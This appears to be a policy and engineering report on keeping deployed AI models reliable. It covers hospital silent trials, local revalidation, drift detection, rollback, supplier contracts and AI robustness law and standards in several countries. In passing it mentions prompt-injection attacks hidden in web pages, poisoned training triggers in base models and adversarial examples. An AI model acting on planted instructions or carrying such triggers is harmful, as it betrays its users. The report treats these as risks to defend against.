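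Free software can generate some robustness tests, but much of it is no longer under active development. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) examined 28 tools on GitHub and counted a tool as active if its main code had changed in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. Five tools were active and 22 were inactive, including CleverHans, the tool with the most GitHub stars. The remaining tool had been archived by its owner. The paper gives two figures for the median time a tool stayed active, 3.39 and 2.89 years.

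A tool that is no longer updated may still work. The code of AutoAttack, the standard test for defended image classifiers, last changed in 2023, and a fixed set of attacks makes results from different years comparable. But an old tool may not run with current software, and it lacks newer attacks. The bigger problem for the hospital is that most of these tools test only for deliberate attacks, so it will have to write its own test for late laboratory results.

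### A trial that staff don't see

In a silent trial, the model runs on current patients' data, but the staff who treat them don't see its predictions. The hospital later compares the predictions with what happened.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model tested at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which ones would need surgery. It had an AUROC of 0.90 on a random test sample of the original data. In the silent trial, from August to December 2020, it flagged every kidney and its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance.

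The main cause of the model's poor performance on the new images was their file format. The original images were JPEGs, and the new ones were PNGs. When the engineers saved the new images as JPEGs before the model read them, the original model's AUROC rose to 0.84. The team had first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger and had more blockages on the right side, but giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51.

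They then retrained it on data from the first silent trial and ran a second one, where it scored 0.92. It flagged 99% of the kidneys that needed surgery but also 48% of those that didn't, so only about one flagged kidney in five needed an operation.

This is good evidence for silent trials, because the team found a failure that the random test had missed, identified the cause, and checked the repair on new patients. The failure occurred even though the model hadn't moved to another hospital. But suppliers may mean different things by a "silent trial". *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* included 75 articles from 2015 to 2025 and found no formal guidelines. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports huge variation in how researchers run these trials and what they measure.

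### Why validate locally, and more than once?

Many buyers treat a single external validation as proof that a model will work for them. In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues propose recurring local validation instead. Each hospital tests the model on its own past records, runs it silently, and adjusts it using the data from that run. The hospital then repeats the validation at intervals for as long as it uses the model.

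Youssef and colleagues argue that researchers often choose external datasets because they are available, not because they resemble the hospitals that will use the model. A single test also can't show how a model will perform after patients or equipment change. Many models rely on inputs that reflect how a hospital works, such as when doctors order tests, so Youssef and colleagues would want an explanation if a model that predicts readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

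Kidney-injury models in intensive care lost widely varying amounts of performance at new sites, which supports testing models locally. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) also calls the lack of local evidence a major gap.

Local testing should not replace external validation entirely. An external validation lets a buyer reject a bad product before spending months on a silent trial. It can also expose a shortcut that a local test would miss because the shortcut happens to work at the buyer's own hospital.

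Youssef and colleagues also want local validation to measure whether a model is useful, which depends on what staff do with its predictions. A silent trial can't measure this because staff don't see the predictions, but a hospital can measure it with a staged release, by switching the model on in one ward, comparing that ward with similar ones that don't have it yet, and then expanding. Starting with one ward also limits the damage from a fault, whereas the software release behind Waymo's school-bus violations went to most of its fleet. If a fault affects one patient in 100, a ward has a 95% chance of encountering it within 300 patients, and the other wards avoid it if staff recognise the problem. A small first stage will usually miss much rarer faults.

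### How many patients does a check need?

Suppose the score was right for 90% of patients at launch, and the hospital wants to know whether its accuracy has fallen to 87%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. These choices correspond to 1.645 and 0.842 standard errors, so the number of patients with known outcomes must be

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.90\times 0.10} + 0.842\sqrt{0.87\times 0.13}}{0.90-0.87}\right)^2 \approx 670$$

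| Fall in accuracy | Patients needed | At 100 patients a week | At 10 patients a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | 69 | under a week | 7 weeks |
| 90% to 87% | 670 | 7 weeks | 15 months |
| 90% to 89% | 5,700 | 13 months | 11 years |

These figures assume that the original 90% is exact. If the hospital also has to estimate it from a sample, it needs about 1,400 patients in each period to detect the three-point fall. Repeating the test also raises the chance of at least one false alarm, which reaches 46% over a year if the hospital tests new patients every month.

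Overall accuracy is a poor measure when few patients have the condition. To detect the same fall in sensitivity, the hospital needs 670 patients with sepsis. If 7% of stays involve sepsis, as at Michigan, that takes about 9,600 stays.

A small hospital therefore can't detect a modest decline quickly, even with diligent staff. It also has to pay people to extract the records and interpret the results. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju interviewed 21 experts for *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025) and found that monitoring was improvised even at large academic centres. One interviewee expected a model that worked at such a centre to fail unnoticed at a community clinic in southern Idaho. Poorer countries face the same problem with fewer specialists and often less complete records. Youssef and colleagues suggest that a hospital without past data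 can start with the silent stage, but it still has to record outcomes reliably.

This objection applies more to small declines than to large ones. The kidney model flagged every scan, which a clinic would notice within a few dozen patients. A small hospital can check for a failure that large, and it could pool its results with other hospitals to look for smaller declines.

### When outcomes arrive late

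While a hospital waits to learn which patients had sepsis, it can check the inputs every day, including how many are missing, how late they arrive and how old the patients are. These checks are worthwhile because Kopanitsa found a link between missing inputs and poor calibration. They can reveal a change in the data, but not whether it harms the predictions.

A change in a model's input data may not reveal its own cause. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening time drops, subscribers may be listening less, and more of them will probably leave. But the drop could also come from a broken link between two databases that filled the records with zeros, in which case subscribers are no more likely to leave than before.

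Existing methods estimate current performance from old data with known outcomes, but each assumes one cause or the other. The table shows how far their estimates were from the model's real F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases caught.

| What really changed | Error if one assumes no change | Error if one assumes the people changed | Error if one assumes the recording changed |
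|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A database link broke | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

With the wrong assumption, the estimate was worse than if the company had assumed that nothing had changed.

Counterfactual model testing reproduces changes in the patient mix and in missing data on old records. Suppose the hospital has records for 1,000 past patients with known outcomes, 20% of whom were over 70. Half of today's patients are over 70, and the system's logs show that lactate readings are now missing for an extra 40% of patients. Engineers delete the lactate readings from 40% of the old records and rerun the model. The model is right for 90% of the younger patients and 80% of the older ones. Weighting the two groups equally, to match today's patients, gives an estimated accuracy of 85%.

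They then restore the lactate results and get 92% and 88%, or 90% overall. Repairing the laboratory link should therefore gain about 5 points. With the old mix of ages, they would have estimated a gain of only 3.2 points.

Leest and colleagues tested the method on 15 real datasets with simulated faults. On the 12 from a public benchmark, its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 1.7 points when inputs were missing, compared with 2.6 for reweighting the old data alone and 3.4 for assuming no change. In a simulation of 12 weeks at the music service, the method also helped to decide what to repair. In one week, a failed link affected many records, but repairing it would have gained little. An altered payment code mattered much more.

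However, the method missed a sharp decline in week 8, when the rate at which subscribers left almost doubled. It assumes that people with the same unaffected characteristics still have the same outcomes, so a hospital could not rely on it to detect the effect of a new disease or treatment. The main tests also assumed engineers had identified every fault correctly, and nobody has yet tried the method on a live system.

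### Seven hospitals in Toronto

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested data-shift detection and model retraining on the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their model predicted each day whether an inpatient would die in hospital within two weeks. They trained it on records from 2010 to 2018 and simulated its use from March 2019 to August 2020.

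Their detector works before anyone knows which patients will die. It tests whether the model's predictions for recent patients follow the same distribution as its predictions for earlier ones. If twice as many patients as usual get a high predicted risk, something has changed.

The detector found a shift when a model was moved from community hospitals to academic ones, but not in the other direction. The move lowered AUROC by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or older. The detector found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which checks for heart damage. But it did find shifts when another hospital changed how often it ordered two other blood tests, and AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. A hospital would have struggled to predict which laboratory change would matter. The detector found no shift for the pandemic period as a whole, but it did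 flag April 2020, during the first wave.

Training on all seven hospitals raised AUROC by about 0.04. The gain at community hospitals was slightly larger, at 0.05, when the model was first trained on community hospitals only. Retraining whenever the detector found a shift worked better than retraining on a fixed schedule.

Subasri and colleagues report that this triggered retraining raised AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with leaving the model unchanged. That figure is hard to believe, because even if the retrained model had reached 0.90, the unchanged one would have scored 0.46, which is worse than chance. A gain of about 0.04 would fit their other results better. They also compared many retraining settings, apparently on the same period, which would make the best one look better than it would on new data.

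Like other automatic adaptation, automatic retraining still requires somebody to know what caused the shift. If a broken link cuts off lactate results and the model is retrained to do without them, it may perform worse when the results return. Each retrained model is also a new release and needs the same tests as the first.

### Switching it off and reporting what happened

When a check fails, somebody must have the authority to switch the score off. The hospital should keep the previous version together with the software that fed it data, since an old model may not work with new inputs. Going back to that version helps if the update caused the fault. If the patients or the laboratory changed, the old version may fail too, and nurses will have to return to the routine they used before the score, so they need to keep practising it.

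Without such arrangements, faults can last a long time. One expert whom Owens and colleagues interviewed had worked at an institution whose laboratory system produced wrong results for six months, until a researcher happened to notice. A risk score that used those results would have failed too, although the laboratory system was not itself an AI model. Other hospitals would learn what to look for from a published review of the incident.

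Hospitals have reasons not to look for harms from their models, however. Owens and colleagues point out that institutions aren't always liable for harms they say they didn't know about, and their interviewees described a fear of being "left behind" in adopting AI. The sample was small and came partly from personal contacts, so it can't show how common these attitudes are. A simple remedy is to give one named person responsibility for each model, including the decision to retire it. Otherwise an old model may stay in use after its replacement arrives, as Epic's original sepsis model did.

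### Reporting weaknesses that have no patch

A researcher who finds a security flaw in ordinary software usually tells the vendor, who fixes the code and sends every customer the same patch. Customers can check their version number to see whether they need it. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022) explains why this process works badly for learned models.

Developers can rarely fix a machine-learning model by correcting a faulty line of code, and retraining may only partly help. In one competition to defend image classifiers, the winner's accuracy fell from 79% to 62%, yet attacks still succeeded more than half the time. Retraining can also be too expensive. OpenAI left a known error in its language model GPT-3 because it did not consider the error serious enough to justify spending an estimated $4.6 million on retraining. A vendor may therefore know about a weakness and decide not to fix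 it.

If a model adapts to each customer, one copy may have a weakness that another lacks, so the version number no longer identifies the customers at risk. Customers may need a working attack to test their own copies. Lohn and Hoffman thought that publishing such attacks was less risky than publishing attacks on ordinary software, because attacks on models often failed outside the laboratory.

Later results partly support them. Most stickers failed to fool real cars, but a person could easily copy the ring attack on the Go program KataGo. The 2025 poisoning experiments add another difficulty, because a trigger planted in a base model's training data could reach many products built on that model.

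Lohn and Hoffman conclude that researchers should warn users as well as vendors, and suggest measures that users can take themselves. A car fleet operator could add a second sensor, and a phone owner could turn off face recognition.

### Do these practices reduce failures?

There is little direct evidence from working hospitals. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched four databases for empirical studies of clinical AI after development and included only 18. Few of these monitored a system in live use, and that evidence came mostly from richer countries, with an emphasis on radiology. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, cites a study in which 84% of guidance frameworks for introducing medical AI covered planning but only 24% covered improvement after deployment. Support for automatic retraining came largely from past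 records, simulations or artificial data.

Silent trials have the best support of the practices described here, because the kidney team could measure both the failure and the recovery. The evidence for monitoring and retraining comes more from simulations, and the evidence for rollback and incident reviews comes from accidents and engineering experience. The Toronto and music-service studies measured the quality of predictions, not whether anyone was better off. To learn whether monitoring prevents harm, researchers could introduce it at some hospitals before others and compare how many sepsis cases staff treated late.

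### What to put in the contract

Buyers can make suppliers do some of this work, beyond any legal duty to monitor, but they have to ask before they sign.

| Demand | What it allows the buyer to do |
|---|---|
| A written operating domain, with results for each test site | Compare its own patients with those in the tests |
| A silent trial before full payment | Withdraw if the model fails locally |
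| Logs of inputs, predictions and software versions | Trace faults and check predictions once outcomes are known |
| Notice of updates, with the right to delay or reverse them | Repeat its tests before the new version affects patients |
| The version, settings and date of every robustness tool used | Repeat the supplier's tests, as Owotogbe and colleagues recommend |
| Prompt warning of known weaknesses and of incidents elsewhere | Reduce the risk when no patch exists |
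| Freedom to publish its results | Warn other buyers |

The contract's terms have to be measurable. For example, the supplier could promise that the score will catch at least 60% of the next 200 sepsis cases and that at least one alarm in five will be correct. A model that really catches 60% would, by chance, catch fewer than 55% of 200 cases about one time in 14, so the contract should allow a second test before the hospital cancels. It should also settle who pays for retesting after each update, because a small hospital could otherwise have to pay for twelve validations a year if its supplier updates the model every month.

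## What do laws and standards require in different countries?

A law can set a minimum for every buyer, including hospitals that don't know what to ask for in a contract or are too small to insist on it. How much the law reduces fragility depends on whether suppliers must test robustness and reach a fixed score before sale, whether anyone must monitor performance and report incidents afterwards, and who can stop or recall the system. Most countries regulate AI product by product, so the table compares rules for particular products.

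| Rules | Robustness test before sale? | Numerical threshold? | Monitoring? | Incident reports? | Who can stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk AI (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Yes | The supplier chooses one | Yes | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days | National authorities or the EU's AI Office |
| US, medical devices | No general rule | None for all devices | Some devices | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | The FDA |
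| US, driverless cars | No federal test | None | No general duty to measure performance | Crashes and safety defects | NHTSA, and states that issue permits |
| UK, self-driving cars (full scheme planned for 2027) | Yes, a safety test | No, a "careful and competent" driver | Yes | Left to regulations | The Transport Secretary |
| China, public generative AI | Yes, mainly of content | Yes, 90% acceptable answers | Yes, of content | Illegal content | The internet regulator and other agencies |
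| South Korea, high-impact AI | No, certification is voluntary | None | Part of risk management | No general duty | The science ministry |

### The robustness duty in the EU's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act puts its main duties on suppliers of "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as screening job applicants or scoring borrowers, or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. *Article 15* of the Act requires these systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life.

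Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those in their environment, which would cover a laboratory that returns lactate results three hours late. They must also withstand attempts to exploit their weaknesses. The article covers poisoned training data and adversarial examples, the attacks that worried Tarraf, under cybersecurity.

Article 15 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" but doesn't specify how much resilience is enough. Adversarial training usually lowers ordinary accuracy, so a supplier can't maximise both accuracy and resistance to attack, and the article doesn't rank them. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal shortcomings in these provisions, which they think earlier research had neglected.

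Article 15 sets no numerical thresholds. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 9*, suppliers must test a system before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they define in advance to suit its purpose. One supplier of a sepsis score could aim to catch 60% of cases and another 80%, and both could pass their own tests. Article 13 requires them to disclose the accuracy and robustness they tested for, but a hospital can compare the two products only if the suppliers defined sepsis in the same way and tested their products on similar patients.

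The European Commission's text of *Article 72* requires suppliers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance after the sale, for as long as the system is in use. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan. If a supplier finds that its system no longer meets the Act's requirements, it must correct, withdraw or recall it.

The European Commission's text of *Article 73* of the AI Act gives suppliers up to 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if someone has died, and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Authorities must act within seven days of a report. For medical devices, the Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already covers injuries to patients.

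Whether an incident is "serious" depends on the harm it causes, so a model can become much worse without triggering a report. The sepsis system whose calibration slope fell to 0.69 might never lead to one, since doctors could rarely tell which patient a wrong prediction had harmed. The supplier's monitoring should detect the decline, but other hospitals whose systems have the same weakness might not hear about it.

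Most of these duties don't apply directly to driverless cars or aircraft. The EU regulates these vehicles under separate laws and plans to add similar requirements to those laws.

### Why the duties start later

Suppliers don't have to meet the European Union's high-risk requirements yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were late, which would have made compliance much more expensive.

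Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. A supplier that lawfully sold one copy before the deadline can keep selling the same model afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The exemption spares companies from rebuilding old products, but it also gives them a reason not to fix a fragile design, because a major repair could end the exemption.

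Incident reporting starts on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, and the Omnibus did not change that date. But the Omnibus postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so the reporting duty has little practical effect until those rules apply. The Act also called for Commission guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission only opened a consultation on a draft that September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

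The Omnibus also moved machinery out of the AI Act's main regime, with equivalent safety rules due by August 2028. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where the law for other products already gives equal protection. It can then limit the Act's requirements, including Article 15, for those products.

### The missing robustness standard

Engineers will have to look to harmonised standards to learn what "appropriate" means. These are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the corresponding legal duty. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists robustness among the subjects the Commission has asked the standards bodies to cover.

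The first standard covers quality management, which concerns how a company organises its work, such as who approves a release and where it records test results. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard in July, and Digital Policy Alert dates its legal effect to 14 October 2026. A company could follow the standard carefully and still sell a fragile model if it chose easy tests.

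Work on robustness is at a much earlier stage. The voluntary robustness guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, refers to a planned standard that combined accuracy and robustness. By July 2026, the list in *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, had no part on either subject. A separate robustness project began on 4 August 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* from DIN, the German standards body.

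DIN dates the start of work on the cybersecurity standard to November 2024, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* forecasts its publication in January 2027, 26 months later. If the robustness standard takes as long, it will appear in October 2028, after both postponed deadlines. It may take less time, because its drafters can reuse material from the combined draft.

The cybersecurity draft covers poisoning and adversarial examples. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, it provides objective criteria for deciding whether a defence achieves its goal. The draft's value will depend on whether those criteria require testing each defence with attacks designed for it, since many defences of image classifiers looked strong only because they made the standard attack fail.

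### Who pays when software causes harm?

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products marketed after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether a company sells it in a device or provides it online. It doesn't cover free and open-source software unless someone supplies it as part of a business. People can claim under it for death, injury, property damage, and loss of data that they didn't use professionally. They can't claim under it for a purely financial loss, such as one caused by a fragile credit model wrongly refusing a loan.

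The injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove negligence. Courts judge defects by the safety that people are entitled to expect, and may consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale. Under the old rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. The new Directive removes that defence if the manufacturer controlled the software updates and the defect came from an update or from the lack of one needed for safety.

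Suppose a hospital's new scanner makes an image model miss tumours. If the model's supplier could have prevented this with a safety update, it can't defend itself merely by showing that the model worked when it was sold. The supplier might argue that somebody else chose the scanner and that it was outside the conditions the supplier had specified, so a written operating domain matters in court as well as in engineering.

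Patients would struggle to prove what went wrong inside a neural network, so courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, but a breach of Article 15 of the AI Act can't support this presumption until the Act's high-risk duties start. A company can still defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though some countries may restrict this defence. That would be hard to argue for a hospital-specific shortcut, because Zech and colleagues described one in 2018.

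### Voluntary guidance and binding powers in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on the robustness of AI. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government measurement agency, published an AI Risk Management Framework. It divides risk management into governing, mapping, measuring and managing. Under "measure", a developer should show that a system is valid and reliable, document how far its results apply beyond the conditions in which it was developed, and monitor it in use. Following the framework is voluntary, although a customer can require it in a contract.

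NIST also publishes a taxonomy of attacks, updated in March 2025, which gives engineers a common vocabulary. It sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, and by the stage of learning that the attack targets. For models that make predictions, it separates evasion (altering an input), poisoning and attacks on privacy. For generative models, it adds attacks through prompts, including hostile instructions hidden in a web page that the model reads. Engineers can use it to list which attacks a test covered, since a test with altered images, for example, provides no evidence about poisoned training data.

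The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has binding powers over medical devices. Most AI devices reach the market through its 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* warns that this lets gaps in evidence pass from one device to the next. If device B is equivalent to A, and C to B, all three can be sold without anyone first testing any of them on patients.

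A change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally requires a new application. This requirement could discourage a supplier from retraining a model that has become less accurate, so Congress authorised "predetermined change control plans" in 2022. The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024. In a plan, the supplier describes the changes it expects to make, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the supplier can make those changes without another application.

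For the sepsis score, a plan might allow retraining on each hospital's records once a year. The protocol could require every new version to catch at least 60% of cases in a held-out test, with no significant drop for patients over 65. A version that failed would not be released. Extending the score from adults to children would change its intended use, so the supplier would have to apply again. Such plans are a sensible response to fragility because the FDA reviews the method of repair before it is needed. But the agency doesn't retest each new version, and a plan can't include a change that nobody foresaw.

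Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, usually within 30 days, but within five working days if urgent action is needed to prevent substantial harm. They must also report malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they happened again. The FDA can order a recall when a device is reasonably likely to cause death or serious harm, but companies start most recalls themselves.

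Federal law does not have NHTSA approve cars before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, which contain no general test of how well software drives. They must report a safety defect within five working days of identifying it, and NHTSA can order a recall after an investigation. A separate order, first issued in 2021, requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles. The order does not cover a driverless car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, and NHTSA opened its Waymo investigation after a media report. States can use permits to address some of what the federal rules leave out, as California did when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways.

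### What do recalls reveal?

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices that the FDA had cleared with the agency's recall records up to November 2024. Sixty devices (6.3%) had been recalled, some more than once, for a total of 182 recall events. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these events. Of all the recall events, 43.4% happened within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for all 510(k) devices.

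The 43.4% is a share of recall events, not the share of devices that fail in their first year. In that year, 96.6% of devices had no recall, and after five years 91.8% still had none.

Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation. The odds were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies, which made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that these companies may rush products to market. The companies may also sell more units or have larger departments that look for faults, and the study didn't adjust for either.

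A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found weaker evidence that validation is important. It examined 903 devices, of which 43 had been recalled by August 2024.

| Type of device | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| With a clinical performance study | 505 | 2.6% |
| Without one | 218 | 7.8% |
| No information about a study | 180 | 7.2% |
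| Software only | 664 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 12.1% |

Ren and colleagues then adjusted for other device characteristics. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a 3.7% chance of recall within a year with a clinical study and 4.9% without one. The uncertainty ranges, 1.2% to 12.7% and 1.6% to 16.8%, overlap heavily. Hardware was much more clearly associated with recalls, so part of the raw difference in the table may come from the kinds of device that companies chose to study.

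Neither study measures fragility directly. A recall may concern an overheating part or a confusing label, and the problems most often reported for recalled products involved how people used the device. Lee and colleagues also had to leave out software updates that nobody labelled as recalls. And a model whose accuracy slowly declines at one hospital won't be recalled if nobody notices. A low recall rate is therefore poor evidence that devices are robust.

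### Five other countries

China sets the most explicit numerical requirements, though they mainly concern content. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI require providers to improve the accuracy and reliability of their services' output. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before they open to the public. A 2024 technical document, followed by a national standard that took effect in November 2025, explains how to test these services. Providers build a bank of at least 2,000 questions, sample at least 1,000 of them and need acceptable answers to at least 90% of the sample. Providers that find illegal content must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities, who can suspend the service.

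A 90% pass rate on a question bank is an average, so it doesn't measure robustness. A provider can pass even if small changes in wording make its model fail, unless the bank contains several versions of each question. China requires trials within the country for the highest-risk medical devices, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026).

The United Kingdom has no general AI statute. A 2023 white paper made "safety, security and robustness" one of five principles for existing regulators to apply, without giving them a legal duty to do so. Self-driving cars have their own statute, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, under which a car needs authorisation before it can legally drive itself. The government's safety principles must aim for these cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a higher standard than the average driver.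 The Act also provides for monitoring cars in use and lets the Transport Secretary suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Suppliers of "high-impact" AI, which includes some medical and transport systems, must have a risk management plan, human oversight and documentation of their safety measures. The Act encourages them to obtain certification beforehand but doesn't require it. The science ministry can investigate violations and order a company to stop them. Additional duties apply to the largest models, depending on how much computation was used to train them. The ImageNet and Go results showed that the amount of computation is a poor predictor of whether a model will cope with a particular change.

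Japan, whose framework Mirugwe describes as adaptive, lets manufacturers of medical devices obtain approval for planned improvements in advance, much like the FDA's change plans. India's 2025 draft guidance puts AI imaging software in the second-highest of four risk classes and calls for clinical validation. Mirugwe illustrates why local tests matter in India with an algorithm for diabetic eye disease, which had a sensitivity of 87% in validation but between 60% and 80% in public screening in the north of the country. Its specificity was as low as 14%, at which it would wrongly flag 860 of every 1,000 healthy people. The screening programme's simpler cameras took poorer pictures, which partly explains the weaker results.

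### What the standards ask an engineer to do

International standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. ISO/IEC 24029 is a series on the robustness of neural networks. iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021) describes the first part as an overview of existing methods. According to Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*, the second part covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods, the kind of proof used in the verification competitions. A third part, which ELOT's *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3* lists as a draft, covers the same steps for statistical methods.

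An engineer following the series would first write down a property, such as that a classifier's label should not change when an image gets up to 10% brighter. The engineer would then use a formal method to try to prove this for every brightness in the range. If the network is too large for that, the engineer can test random images and brightness levels and count the failures. With no failures in 3,000 independent trials, the engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1% for images drawn in the same way. An attacker might still find a rare image that fails, and the result doesn't cover other changes to the image, such as snow. The standards provide methods, but the engineer still has to choose the property and the acceptable failure rate.

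Carmakers use several standards together. ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. ISO 21448 deals with inadequate designs, such as a camera that has no fault but can't recognise an unusual layout of cones. Engineers following it list situations that might trigger a dangerous response, test and improve the car's behaviour in them, and search for dangerous situations they haven't thought of. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies these ideas to AI. Under this standard, engineers derive safety requirements for the model, check that the training and test data cover the operating domain, justify why the remaining risk is acceptable, and monitor the model on the road.

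Such a process wouldn't by itself have prevented Waymo's trouble with school buses, but a team that had listed "car is blocking a stopped school bus" as a triggering situation would have had a reason to retest it before the release.

Under DO-178C, the established standard for aircraft software, engineers trace each piece of code to a written requirement and test it against that requirement. They can't trace a neural network's parameters this way, because no requirement corresponds to a single parameter. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency therefore proposed "learning assurance" in guidance updated in 2024. Under this approach, engineers define the operating domain, show that the data cover it, control the training process, and check that the finished model behaves the same way on the aircraft's computer. This gives regulators a way to judge a learned system, but they rely on an argument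 that the data were good enough instead of a check of each requirement.

### Does approval rest on accuracy before sale?

Mirugwe argues that countries' rules for medical AI share the flaw of approving tools for sale based on accuracy, without requiring prospective validation among the people who will use them.

The first half of this charge is too broad. The 510(k) process checks whether a device is equivalent to an earlier one, which may be an even weaker test than accuracy. China's local trials and India's draft rules, both mentioned by Mirugwe, go beyond a benchmark score. So did the FDA's 2018 authorisation of IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease. Its makers ran a prospective trial with 900 patients in ordinary clinics, with targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity set in advance. Outside medicine, the charge fits American driverless cars badly, because they have no federal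 approval process.

Mirugwe also writes that 96.4% of AI devices in the United States were cleared through 510(k) "without clinical trial evidence". That process doesn't require a prospective trial, but companies may still have run them. Ren and colleagues found some kind of clinical performance study for 505 of 903 devices, though many of these may have used old records.

The second half of the criticism is much stronger, because none of the rules compared here generally requires a supplier to show that a model works at a particular hospital before that hospital relies on it. Even a trial in the country where the model will be used can miss a change in file format like the one that disabled the kidney model in Toronto. The monitoring that the EU requires may eventually catch such failures, but it starts after the sale and depends on hospitals supplying data.

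If the law required a prospective trial everywhere, a small hospital could need more than a year to collect enough cases, and its patients would go without a useful tool in the meantime. Lee and colleagues instead suggest a time-limited clearance that lapses unless the supplier provides confirming data. Patients could then benefit from the device while the supplier collects the evidence, provided the regulator actually withdraws devices whose suppliers don't deliver it.

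### Why not set a pass mark?

Regulators give several reasons for avoiding fixed thresholds. NIST's framework doesn't prescribe a tolerance for risk because the acceptable level depends on the use. The AI Act likewise ties its tests and security measures to a system's purpose and circumstances. The British white paper warned that rigid requirements could hold back innovation and make it harder to respond to new technology.

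The first reason is sound, because if a disease is rare, a program that calls everybody healthy could pass a rule requiring 95% accuracy. A sensitivity requirement avoids this problem, but a supplier could meet it by flagging nearly everyone or by choosing an easier definition of the disease. With an AUROC pass mark of 0.75, Epic's original sepsis model would have passed on the company's figures and failed on the Michigan team's.

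Very low failure rates are also impractical to measure. Aviation rules use a figure of about one per billion flight hours for failures that would destroy an airliner. To demonstrate that rate by testing alone, with 95% confidence, engineers would need about three billion flight hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight. Regulators therefore apply this figure to equipment whose failure rate engineers can calculate from its parts, and judge software by how carefully engineers developed it.

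The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles suggest a target of at most one death per ten million hours of operation, but manufacturers can use a different measure if they justify it. A fleet would need about 30 million hours without a death to show from driving alone that it meets the target. At two million miles a week and an average of 20 mph, that would take nearly six years, and the earlier hours might no longer count after a major software update.

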